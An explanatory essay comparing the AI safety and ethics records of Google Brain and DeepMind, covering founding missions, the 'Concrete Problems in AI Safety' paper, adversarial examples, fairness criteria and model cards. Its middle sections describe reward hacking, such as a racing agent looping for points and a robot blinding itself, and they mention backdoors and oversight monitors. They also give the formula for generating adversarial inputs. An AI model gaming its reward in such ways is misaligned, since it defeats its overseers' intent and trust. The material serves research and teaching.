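# Google Brain's safety and ethics record compared with DeepMind's

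## What were Google Brain and DeepMind, and why compare them?

Google Brain and DeepMind were separate artificial intelligence (AI) labs that Google owned. Google Brain was its in-house lab for deep learning, a branch of AI in which large networks of simple mathematical functions learn from examples. DeepMind was a London start-up that Google bought in January 2014. In April 2023 Google merged them into Google DeepMind, which now builds the company's Gemini models.

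The two labs worked in the same field, published at many of the same conferences and ultimately answered to the same executives, but they were founded for different reasons. DeepMind's founders believed that advanced AI could be very dangerous, and they set conditions on its use when they sold the company. Brain's founders wanted to see how far very large neural networks could go and what they could do for Google's products. Brain's record therefore gives a rough idea of how a big Google AI lab behaves when it wasn't founded out of worry about AI, which makes DeepMind's record easier to interpret.

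### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in November 2010. They wanted to build general AI, a system that could learn to do almost anything, when most AI programs did one job. Hassabis, the chief executive, told Fortune that the mission was to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else".

That slogan does not mention safety. Evidence of the founding safety mission (the founders' concern with the risks of advanced AI, and the terms they got from Google because of it) comes from elsewhere, starting with Legg. In a 2011 interview, within about a year of the company's founding, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, and added that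 he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He also thought human-level machine intelligence was as likely as not by 2028, a forecast that TIME returned to in a later profile. He told the magazine that he often used to ask job applicants about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do practically any mental task a person can) might arrive and what risks it might pose, to see how they reacted. He recalled that many people found that sort of thing "completely bonkers".

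The interview is better evidence than the hiring story because it dates from the time, while the story was recalled years later, when worry about AGI had become far more common. But in the same interview Legg doubted that anyone could do much about the danger yet. He saw a chicken-and-egg problem, in which it was hard to see how researchers could make a human-level system safe when they did not agree on what intelligence was or how such a system would work. He thought some theoretical questions could be usefully studied, but that abstract analysis without a "concrete and grounded understanding of AGI" would be very shaky. DeepMind therefore started with a conviction about the danger but, judging by Legg's answers, no research programme to address it. Publishing few safety papers in its first years would not by itself show that the conviction was insincere.

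Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind on 26 January 2014, and reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. According to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis got Google to pledge that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. Google also promised an ethics board, though neither company would later name its members. Such terms are stronger evidence of the founders' concern than statements in an interview, because a seller who insists on conditions has less room to bargain over everything else.

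DeepMind stayed in London, and Hassabis kept running it as a separate company within the group. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had until that year counted DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the investments with less immediate effect on the business. People inside the company typically saw DeepMind as working on ideas that might never be used directly in Google's products.

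DeepMind became famous for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. One early breakthrough that Google DeepMind names in its own history of the two labs is DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from only the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, in March 2016. AlphaFold, from 2020, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. By 2020, DeepMind had published more than a thousand papers, thirteen of them in *Nature* or *Science*.

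### Google Brain

Brain began in 2011 inside X, Google's lab for long-shot ideas. Its founders were Jeff Dean, who had designed much of the computing infrastructure behind Google's products; Greg Corrado, a Google researcher; and Andrew Ng, a visiting professor from Stanford. According to X's *Brain*, they wanted to see if they could move machine learning from the lab into everyday products much faster. The project became known for an experiment in which the team linked 16,000 processors into one neural network and fed it images from 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned to recognise cats without being told what a cat looks like.

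In late 2012 the team moved from X to Google Research. Dean led it, and from April 2018 he headed Google's whole AI division.

Figures for Brain's size are scarce. *Lessons in practical machine intelligence*, a set of slides by Corrado from about 2015 or 2016, describes a three-person project that had grown into a team of over 100 scientists and engineers. *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research* (Dean, 2017) reports that the team hosted more than 50 interns a year and that 36 people had just joined its one-year training programme. Neither source shows how large Brain was at the merger or how its size then compared with DeepMind's. The combined lab had about 6,000 employees in 2025.

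Brain's best-known products are tools that other people use to build AI. TensorFlow, which Google released for free in 2015, is software for building and training neural networks. The Transformer, a network design that Brain researchers introduced in 2017, underlies almost all large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on it, as Alba and Love noted, and so did Google's own chatbot, Bard. Brain made products, but like DeepMind it also did basic research, including some of the most consequential of the decade.

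Corrado's slides listed three aims for the team: scalable deep learning software, great deep learning research, and deep learning in real products. By 2016 the team had a motto, "Make machines intelligent. Improve people's lives." In 2017, Google Research's *Google Brain Team's Mission* gave a fuller statement that included a research philosophy. Brain's scientists set their own agendas and chose how involved to be with products. They published openly, and the team kept a mix of basic and applied projects because it believed that hard applications sharpen research questions and that breakthroughs make new applications possible. The statement does not mention AI safety or the risks of AI.

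That silence is weak evidence, because the statement doubled as a recruiting notice (it ends with an invitation to apply) and DeepMind's slogan didn't mention safety either. Dean's answers in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit in 2016 are better evidence. According to *Why AI needs diversity*, an article from the Australian Computer Society, he said he was not worried about a future "AI apocalypse" but did have concerns about "AI safety and policy" and about the lack of diversity among AI researchers. Legg considered AI the number one risk for the century, so he and Dean disagreed about how bad things could get, but Dean was not indifferent to safety. Researchers in his lab also chose their own problems, so someone who took AI risk more seriously than Dean did was free to work on it.

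### From 2010 to the merger

- **November 2010:** Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind.
- **2011:** Dean, Corrado and Ng start Google Brain at X.
- **Late 2012:** Brain moves from X into Google.
- **January 2014:** Google buys DeepMind.
- **2015:** Google releases Brain's TensorFlow to the public.
- **March 2016:** DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol.
- **2017:** Brain researchers publish the Transformer.
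- **June 2018:** Google adopts its AI Principles.
- **2020:** DeepMind launches AlphaFold.
- **20 April 2023:** Google announces the merger. Hassabis becomes head of Google DeepMind, and Dean becomes Google's chief scientist.

### Safety and ethics

In his Reddit answer, Dean mixed two kinds of concern that this comparison has to separate. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, including systems much more capable than today's. A typical problem is a program that is rewarded for a high score and finds a way to raise it that nobody wanted. AI ethics is research on the harms AI does to people and society, such as discrimination, and on who is responsible for them. A typical problem is a face-recognition system that makes more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with white men, which also raises the question of whether a company should sell it at all.

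AI safety and AI ethics overlap. Researchers in both fields, for example, need ways to find out why a trained model gives a particular output. But the two fields were developed largely by different people, who have often disagreed about which dangers deserve attention first. Google has also sometimes placed the fields in separate parts of the company. When Pichai and Hassabis announced the merger in *Google DeepMind*, they gave the new lab the task of building general AI safely and left "responsible AI" among the subjects for what remained of Google Research.

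Legg feared that AI could cause human extinction, so if the founding mission shaped DeepMind, the effect should be clearest in technical safety. A strong ethics record at Brain would be much weaker evidence about the mission's influence, because Legg's fear gave no reason to expect DeepMind to lead on discrimination or privacy. However, the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google also included an ethics board and a ban on military use, which are closer to ethics than to technical safety because they concern who may use AI and who is accountable for it. It is therefore fair to ask whether DeepMind behaved differently from the rest of Google on those matters too.

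### Google's AI Principles

In June 2018 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published AI Principles for the whole company. He did so after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI helped to analyse drone footage. The principles set out seven aims, including that AI should avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias and be built and tested for safety. They also listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything that breaches international law and human rights. In February 2025 Google removed that list, including the pledge not to pursue weapons.

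The date of the ban on weapons work matters more to this comparison than its wording. Between 2014 and 2018, DeepMind had a promise about military use that Brain lacked. After June 2018, the ban covered Brain as well, so any later refusal of such work by DeepMind can't be attributed to the founders' terms alone.

### Brain as a comparator

The ideal way to learn what effect DeepMind's founding safety mission had would be to rerun history with founders who did not fear AI. The next best way is to use a comparator, a similar case without the feature under study, to estimate what would have happened without it. For example, if a town lowers its speed limit and the next town does not, the second town's accident figures give some idea of what the first could have expected had it kept its old limit. The quality of that estimate depends on how alike the towns are, and on whether drivers who leave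 one end up speeding in the other.

Brain is the closest example of a Google lab without DeepMind's mission. The two labs had the same owner for the same nine years, used the same family of methods, and drew on the same corporate money and computers. Other large AI labs of the period are less useful comparisons. OpenAI's founders gave it a safety mission in 2015, and Facebook's AI lab had a different owner with different practices.

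Still, Brain is only partly comparable to DeepMind. Brain was based in California, inside Google Research and close to the products, while DeepMind was based in London and for years had a separate line in Alphabet's accounts. Any of these confounders could produce a contrast that looks like an effect of the mission.

The labs also worked together. In the same Reddit session, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Google Brain AMA*, Brain staff said that a Brain intern had helped to shape the core component of AlphaGo that let it learn by playing against itself. They also said that the labs had collaborated on a switch to TensorFlow and met regularly about uses of machine learning in health care. If ideas about safety spread through the same contacts, then DeepMind's mission influenced Brain after 2014, which would be an example of spillover, the influence of one case on the other.

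The comparison has a further limit that better data would not remove. Brain's record shows what one Google lab did while Google also owned DeepMind, so it cannot show what Brain would have done if Google had never bought DeepMind. Google's executives might have asked more of Brain on safety because they would have had no London lab to leave the subject to. They might also have asked less, because Hassabis and Legg would not have been in the company to press them on it.

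If Brain did the same thing as DeepMind, a lab at Google evidently did not need a founding safety mission to do it, unless Brain took the idea from DeepMind. DeepMind's mission is one of several possible causes of anything it did that Brain did not. That explanation is stronger if the people involved said at the time that they were acting because of the danger of advanced AI.

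## What did Google Brain contribute to the founding papers of AI safety?

Google Brain's best-known contribution to technical AI safety is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which lists five ways a machine learning system can cause unintended harm and suggests research on each. Three of its six authors worked at Brain: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who were joint first authors, and Dan Mané. The others were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman of OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), credited Brain researchers with leading it.

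Google Brain led one of the founding papers of AI safety, though the lab was not founded with a safety mission. How this affects the comparison with DeepMind depends on where the idea for the paper came from and what Brain did afterwards.

### How the paper came about

Amodei came to the subject through speech recognition. Before Google he had worked at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and had seen systems transcribe American speech almost perfectly but do terribly on other accents. While he was at Google, the company's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. In *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, he said such unpredictable failures worried him more as AI began to control physical things. Researchers had already written about some of these failures, but in scattered papers that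 mostly dealt with one application at a time.

Amodei had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about smarter-than-human AI from outside machine learning. He found them thought-provoking, but he told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that what they described didn't seem actionable. Machine learning researchers largely took "AI safety" to mean a fear that machines would malevolently attack their creators. Amodei wanted problems that people could test on existing systems and that would still matter for far more powerful ones.

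Nothing suggests that Google commissioned the paper. Amodei and Olah later helped to found the AI company Anthropic. In Coconote's transcript of a conversation among its co-founders, Amodei recalls starting the paper to put off another project at Google. He was speaking lightly, years afterwards, but the remark fits Brain's policy of letting scientists choose their own problems. Brain's leaders did help. According to the acknowledgements, Greg Corrado gave detailed feedback, Jeff Dean discussed the work with the authors, and the Brain team encouraged them to publish.

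"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks Shane Legg of DeepMind for detailed feedback, so DeepMind had some influence on it. People outside both labs influenced it more. Informal essays that two of the authors had already written, including Christiano's blog on controlling AI, inspired parts of the paper. A Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano, and the acknowledgements include Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk. Brain supplied the lead authors and Google's name, but much of the concern about advanced AI came from a community that had formed without Brain.

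Google presented the paper soberly. In the company's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Olah wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and described the five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. The paper likewise argues that researchers can discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence. This sober tone was partly a choice of emphasis. Amodei told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful AI, with safety handled badly enough, couldn't destroy humanity. He shared Legg's worry but was less alarmed than Legg had sounded in 2011, because he considered this a tail risk and thought a good outcome more likely.

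People concerned with long-term risk were delighted with the paper. Krakovna (2016), who had given feedback on it, called it "a milestone" in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* and thought the problems relevant to both cleaning robots and higher-stakes systems. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic published, one speaker remembered it as seemingly the "first mainstream" paper on AI safety. The word "mainstream" is important because DeepMind had announced work with Oxford researchers on AI that people can safely interrupt barely two weeks earlier, as eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) pointed out.

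### The five problems

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a case in which a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. Many of their examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to maximise a score called its reward. They sorted accidents by the source of the mistake. The designer may reward the wrong thing, or may know what to reward but be unable to check it often enough. Even with the right reward, the system may do harm because it has learned too little about the world. They illustrated all five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

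*Negative side effects* happen when the reward covers only the task. If a robot earns reward for moving a box across the room, and a vase stands in the way, it will probably knock the vase over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then have to think of damaged walls, short-circuited sockets and everything else the robot might wreck.

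*Reward hacking* means collecting the reward without doing the job. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its vision. If its designer rewards bleach use because offices are usually cleaner when more bleach is used, the robot could pour bleach down the drain. Amodei gave Wiblin a real example from his later work at OpenAI. A boat-racing game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the program learned to circle in a small lagoon full of targets and never finish the race.

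*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising a system when good supervision takes too much time or effort to provide for every decision. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. It could ask people about every object, but the constant questions would make it impractical. Its designers therefore have to use signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and these don't quite match what the office's owners care about.

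*Safe exploration* is the problem of learning by trial and error without trying anything dangerous. The robot has to experiment to find a good way of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Engineers can give a robot helicopter a fixed rule to climb when it gets too near the ground, but they can't write a rule for every way a program running a power grid might fail.

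*Distributional shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it works. A robot that learned to clean factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office dog with soap. This is dangerous because the system may fail without warning. Some of the authors had seen speech recognisers confidently mistranscribe noisy recordings.

### Two remedies and their weaknesses

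*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested discouraging side effects by penalising the robot for changing its surroundings. The simplest version subtracts from the robot's reward an amount that grows with the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the room's present state, $s_i$, and its initial state, $s_0$. This fails because the robot would also have a reason to stop anyone else from changing the room.

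A better version compares what would happen under the robot's plan with what would happen if the robot did nothing, and penalizes the robot only for changes it causes. But doing nothing is sometimes dangerous, such as when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how engineers describe the room, since a spinning fan can count as a constant part of it or as a constant source of change.

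"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers penalising a robot's influence rather than its actual effects. One measure of influence is empowerment, the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's possible actions can carry into its future surroundings. An agent locked in a room has less empowerment than one with the key. But empowerment measures precision of control more than size of impact. A button that cuts power to a million homes counts as one bit, since the agent can only press it or not. Penalising empowerment might even lead a robot to smash a vase now so that it no longer has the option of smashing it later. The paper presents these ideas as starting points. The underlying difficulty is that "impact" is hard to define without already saying what people value.

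The most ambitious proposal against reward hacking in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was to make the reward function an agent. It would search for situations that the cleaning robot rates highly but a human would rate low, and correct the reward accordingly. The checking agent has to be more powerful, in some sense, than the agent it checks, which leaves open how to check the checking agent. Simpler measures also have gaps. A cap on the total reward rules out some extreme strategies but doesn't stop the robot closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess. Engineers can also plant a deliberate loophole and halt the system if it exploits it, but a capable enough system might recognise the trap and exploit a different loophole.

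Researchers still use the list of five problems; *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), for example, cites it. None of the problems has a general solution yet. The clearest recent evidence is *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which studies the failure of networks on slightly altered inputs, a problem closely related to distributional shift.

Critics have questioned the framing more than the individual problems. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, matched three of the problems with real cases and looked for aspects that such frameworks miss. The 2016 paper traces accidents to the point in the technical process where things went wrong. For the Google Photos error, that approach leads more naturally to the training pictures and an overconfident classifier than to the people who tested the product and decided it was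 ready.

### The 2021 list

Five years later, Google's share of a similar paper was much smaller. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) set out a new list of research problems. Its lead author was Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley, and only one of its four authors, Nicholas Carlini, was from Google. The paper does not list his team, so at most a quarter of the authors were from Brain. The other two, Schulman and Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper, when neither was at Google.

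The new list has four parts. Robustness covers rare events and deliberate attacks, such as a stop sign printed on a shirt, which a self-driving car should ignore. Monitoring means detecting problems in a working system, including "backdoors", such as a face-recognition lock trained to open for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Alignment, the closest successor to side effects and reward hacking, means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, even though those values are hard to specify. Systemic safety means using machine learning against wider dangers to AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

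For monitoring, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended better anomaly detectors, programs that warn a human operator when an input or a model's behaviour looks unusual. They acknowledged that detectors for large-scale images could not yet reliably recognise random noise as abnormal if they had not seen that kind before. Too many false alarms would teach operators to ignore the detector.

The tone had also changed. Olah's 2016 announcement treated the problems as minor for the moment. The 2021 paper emphasized long-term risks and rare, extreme ones, and warned that competition could push companies to take shortcuts on safety, as with Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. The paper shows that by 2021 people outside Google were setting the agenda, with a Google researcher as a co-author, but a single paper is not enough to infer that Google would have objected to such language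 in 2016.

### Where the authors went

Amodei left Brain and joined OpenAI in about July 2016, a few weeks after the paper came out. He told Wiblin that he went because OpenAI had very talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside ongoing AI research. Microsoft's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei* describes him as leading safety research at OpenAI. Christiano joined him, and by July 2017 the two made up OpenAI's safety team, with a third member about to start.

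Olah was still at Brain in July 2017, working on ways to see what happens inside neural networks, and moved to OpenAI in 2018. He and Amodei were among the founders of Anthropic in 2021. The Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* lists both *Concrete Problems* and Olah's work at Brain among the earlier achievements of Anthropic's staff. Less is on record about Mané, whom Amodei still described as a Googler in mid-2017.

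The researchers continued this work after they changed employers. In June 2017 Amodei, Christiano and a colleague at OpenAI, together with three DeepMind researchers including Legg, published a method for reinforcement learning from human preferences. It was a direct attempt to address scalable oversight and reward hacking. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns from many such choices to predict what the person would prefer, and the program uses those predictions as its reward. The person compares new clips as the program's behaviour changes, which reveals mistakes in the predicted reward during training.

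Amodei told Wiblin that about half an hour of clicking was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Atari games took a few thousand judgements, a tiny fraction of the roughly ten million steps the program needed to learn a game. He called the method only a small advance on one safety problem. Still, people at OpenAI and DeepMind had turned a proposal from a Brain-led paper into a working system.

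### Did Brain have a long-term safety team?

Google Brain probably had no safety team in July 2017. The best evidence comes from Amodei, who had worked at Brain and was comparing possible employers for listeners who wanted a career in AI safety. He told Wiblin that OpenAI and DeepMind both had safety teams, and described Brain as a more "decentralized" group with a wider set of topics, where Olah "thinks about safety". If Brain had had a safety team, Amodei would probably have mentioned it instead of naming one interested person. He had an interest in recruiting for OpenAI, but he was generous about the alternatives and recommended Brain's one-year training programme.

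The evidence for later years is thinner. After a talk, a Georgia Tech student asked Dean whether Google AI, like DeepMind, was working on getting advanced systems to pursue what people really want. According to the student's post, *Ask AI companies about what they are doing for AI safety*, Dean replied that Google AI did some safety work but concentrated on the nearer term, while DeepMind started from the prospect of "super AGI". He was also more optimistic that researchers could solve such problems as they went along. This is one listener's paraphrase, but it agrees with Dean's 2016 Reddit answer, as ACS reported it. It also suggests that Google's AI chief saw the long-term question as mainly DeepMind's.

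Some Brain researchers who were worried about long-term risks could still work on relevant subjects, as Olah did. But unlike researchers choosing their own subjects, a standing team can hire people for this work and keep it going after its most committed member leaves.

### Adversarial examples

Brain's most sustained work related to technical safety was on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Christian Szegedy of Google and his colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that changes too small for a person to see could change how a network classified an image, and that the same altered images often caused errors in other networks, even ones trained on different images.

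*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation of why adversarial images fool neural networks, and a quick way to make such images. All three authors were at Google, and Ian Goodfellow worked at Brain. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. Many people had supposed that the cause was the networks' complexity.

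Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every input with a positive weight rises by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ and every input with a negative weight falls by $\epsilon$, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, the total rises by 1 for a thousand inputs and by 100 for a hundred thousand. A photograph has many pixel values, so changes that are individually invisible can add up to a large change in the total.

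A real network is not a plain weighted sum, but one can calculate which way to nudge each pixel to increase the network's error. The method does so in a single step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the network's settings and $J$ its error. The gradient, $\nabla_x J$, measures how the error changes with each pixel. The formula keeps only the sign of each value in the gradient and multiplies it by $\epsilon$ to get $\eta$, the change that the attacker adds to the image.

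In the famous demonstration, GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a pattern with $\epsilon = 0.007$, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The picture still looked like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

The panda is only one example, so measurements on a standard set of handwritten digits are more informative. With a larger, visible change that still left the digits readable, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on a mixture of ordinary digits and newly generated adversarial ones, and its error on altered images fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped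 (the error stayed between 86% and 91%), so the improvement came from using changes chosen to cause errors rather than from noisy images in general. The improved network was still badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers.

The work on adversarial examples was important, but its connection to the dangers of advanced AI is indirect. Goodfellow and colleagues presented adversarial examples as a flaw in how networks learn. Two years later, Amodei and colleagues made the connection by pointing out that if a network supplies an agent's reward, an agent searching for high reward may find inputs on which the network is wrong. Most later research still focused on tiny changes to images. Hendrycks and colleagues criticized this focus as too narrow, since malware can evade a detector without resembling a harmless program. They also judged that defences were struggling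 to keep up with attacks.

*Intriguing properties* appeared in December 2013, a month before Google bought DeepMind, so internal pressure from DeepMind cannot have led researchers at Google to start studying these failures.

### The lab or the individuals?

One could take this as proof that a Google lab didn't need a safety mission to do founding work on safety. Brain went beyond tolerating the work on *Concrete Problems*, as it gave its researchers the freedom to write the paper, its leaders commented on it, and the team encouraged them to publish. Anyone who claims that only a lab founded out of fear of AI could have produced such research has to explain why the paper's two lead authors were at Brain.

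The other interpretation is that a few people who happened to work at Brain wrote the paper and then left. Much of the evidence fits this better. Amodei had picked up the long-term concern from writers outside Google, he left within weeks, and Brain seems to have built no team around the agenda. The departures alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because Amodei and Olah later also left OpenAI, which did have a safety mission. It counts more against Brain that the most direct follow-up within a year came from the two labs with safety teams.

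However, Brain may have lacked a safety team partly because DeepMind and OpenAI existed. Amodei could leave for OpenAI, and Google already had a safety team at DeepMind in London. Without those labs, Amodei might have stayed at Brain and hired Christiano there. So Brain's lack of a team is poor evidence that Google would have had none if it had never bought DeepMind.

Brain had people who could identify safety problems, and it let them publish, so DeepMind's founding mission is a weak explanation for good ideas about safety. The mission more plausibly explains why DeepMind chose to employ people whose job was to keep working on those ideas.

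## How did Google Brain study fairness and interpretability?

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers at Google Brain helped write several papers on fairness and interpretability that people in both fields still use. Fairness is the study of whether a system's errors and benefits fall equally on different groups. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it gives a particular output. More people at Brain worked on these subjects than on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and for longer, so this part of the lab's record depends less on one or two individuals.

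### Equality of opportunity

A machine learning model that predicts who will repay a bank loan can discriminate by race even if race is left out of its data. In *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* (2016), Moritz Hardt, a research scientist at Brain, explained that other details about a person can together act as a stand-in for race.

Another approach, demographic parity, requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. But the bank could meet that requirement by choosing applicants carefully in one group and almost at random in the other. And if one group repays less often, even a perfect predictor of repayment would break the rule.

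Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different test. Only Hardt was at Brain. Eric Price was at the University of Texas at Austin and Nathan Srebro at TTI-Chicago, a computer science institute. Under their rule, people who merit the good outcome should receive it at the same rate in every group. Let $Y = 1$ mean that a person would repay, $\hat{Y} = 1$ that the bank approves the loan, and $A$ (0 or 1) the person's group. Then equality of opportunity requires

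$$\Pr\{\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = 1\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = 1\}$$

In words, the chance of approval among people who would repay must be the same in both groups.

In an invented example, two groups have 100 loan applicants each, and the bank approves everyone whose credit score is above a cut-off. A repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700, the amounts that Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt used in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive companion to the paper.

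| | Group 0 | Group 1, original cut-off | Group 1, lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, approved | 60 (75%) | 20 (50%) | 30 (75%) |
| Would default | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, approved | 2 (10%) | 3 (5%) | 9 (15%) |
| Bank's profit | $16,600 | $3,900 | $2,700 |

At first, a creditworthy person has a 75% chance of getting a loan in group 0 and a 50% chance in group 1. Lowering the cut-off for group 1 closes the gap but costs the bank $1,200, because six more defaulters get loans along with ten more people who repay.

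The bank now approves 62 people in group 0 and 39 in group 1. Equality of opportunity allows this difference, but demographic parity does not. If the bank approved 62 people in group 1, at least 22 of them would default, because only 40 people in the group would repay. Hardt and colleagues also defined a stricter rule, equalised odds, which requires equal approval rates among defaulters too. The lower cut-off does not meet this rule, because the bank approves 10% of defaulters in one group and 15% in the other.

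Hardt and colleagues tested the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race recorded as Asian, white, Hispanic or black. They counted a person as a defaulter if they failed to pay a debt on any account for at least 90 days during the next 18 to 24 months. They imagined a lender that makes money only on applicants with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, which was the rate at a common cut-off score of 620. They then worked out the most profitable way to follow each rule.

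| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each race | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify under a single cut-off. Equality of opportunity removed that gap and cost the lender less than a quarter of what demographic parity did. Equalised odds was expensive because the scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups, and the rule requires the lender to judge every group as inaccurately as the one it judges worst.

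The ranking of the rules is more informative than the exact percentages. The researchers chose to measure default on any account because it made the differences between the rules easier to see. The chance of default on a single new loan at the same score was only about 2%, so the experiment doesn't show what a real bank would lose.

Hardt and colleagues also argued that equality of opportunity gives lenders a reason to improve their predictions. A lender that simply maximises profit has little reason to learn how to judge a small group, so creditworthy people in that group may be refused loans. Under equality of opportunity, the lender loses money through extra defaults when it judges the group poorly, and can reduce those losses by collecting better data.

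The definition has a serious, proven limit. One score might mark people down for something like the language they speak at home, which matters only because it reveals their group. Another might use only wealth, which directly affects repayment but differs between groups. Most people would judge these two scores differently. Hardt and colleagues constructed a case in which both have identical statistics, so no test that uses only scores, groups and outcomes can tell them apart. They recommended using their rule to find possible problems and warned that passing it does not prove that a score is fair.

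Equalised odds is also hard to apply in practice. The bank has to know who would have repaid, and its records may be biased. It also has to use applicants' race to set separate cut-offs, which American lending law generally forbids. Other researchers showed in 2016 that equalised odds usually conflicts with another reasonable demand, that a given score should mean the same chance of repayment in every group. Meeting one definition of fairness therefore usually means accepting inequality under the other.

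Equality of opportunity is now a standard measure in fairness research and software. Researchers at Google later adapted it for a classifier in live use, and had to adjust for differences between the groups' data that the original definition does not account for.

### Model cards

A fairness measure is useful only if somebody calculates it and tells the people who use the model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every model they release. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who led Brain's Ethical AI team, were among its nine authors. Eight gave Google addresses, though the paper does not list their teams. The ninth, Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto, later co-wrote the critique of *Concrete Problems*.

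A model card has nine sections. The first sections cover who built the model and how, what they intended it for, and which uses they advise against. Developers then list the factors that might affect its performance, such as skin type, camera or lighting, and explain which measures of error they chose. They describe the test data and, where they can, the training data. Next, they report results separately for each group and for combinations of groups. The card ends with ethical considerations and any remaining warnings.

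Mitchell and colleagues used a failed 1976 lawsuit to explain why error rates should be measured for combinations of groups. A Black woman had accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women, and the judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in factories, so a Black woman had no chance of a job. Measuring error rates separately for women and for Black people can miss the same kind of problem.

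One of their two sample cards described a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When the program classified an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The card lists fun uses, such as finding cheerful photographs, as suitable and judging emotions as unsuitable. It also states that the test data lacked labels for race and skin type, which researchers already knew to be a source of unequal errors.

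The other card covered a program for spotting abusive comments, built by Jigsaw, another Alphabet company. The first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", a fault that users found after its release. Jigsaw's team worked on the bias, and the fifth version did much better. Mitchell and colleagues argued that making cards routinely could help developers catch such faults earlier.

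But a model card's reliability depends on the honesty of the people who write it. Mitchell and colleagues thought cards were unlikely to be standardised enough in the near future to prevent misleading ones, so they also wanted outside audits. They had hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to seek redress, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that cards may serve practitioners and regulators better than those people.

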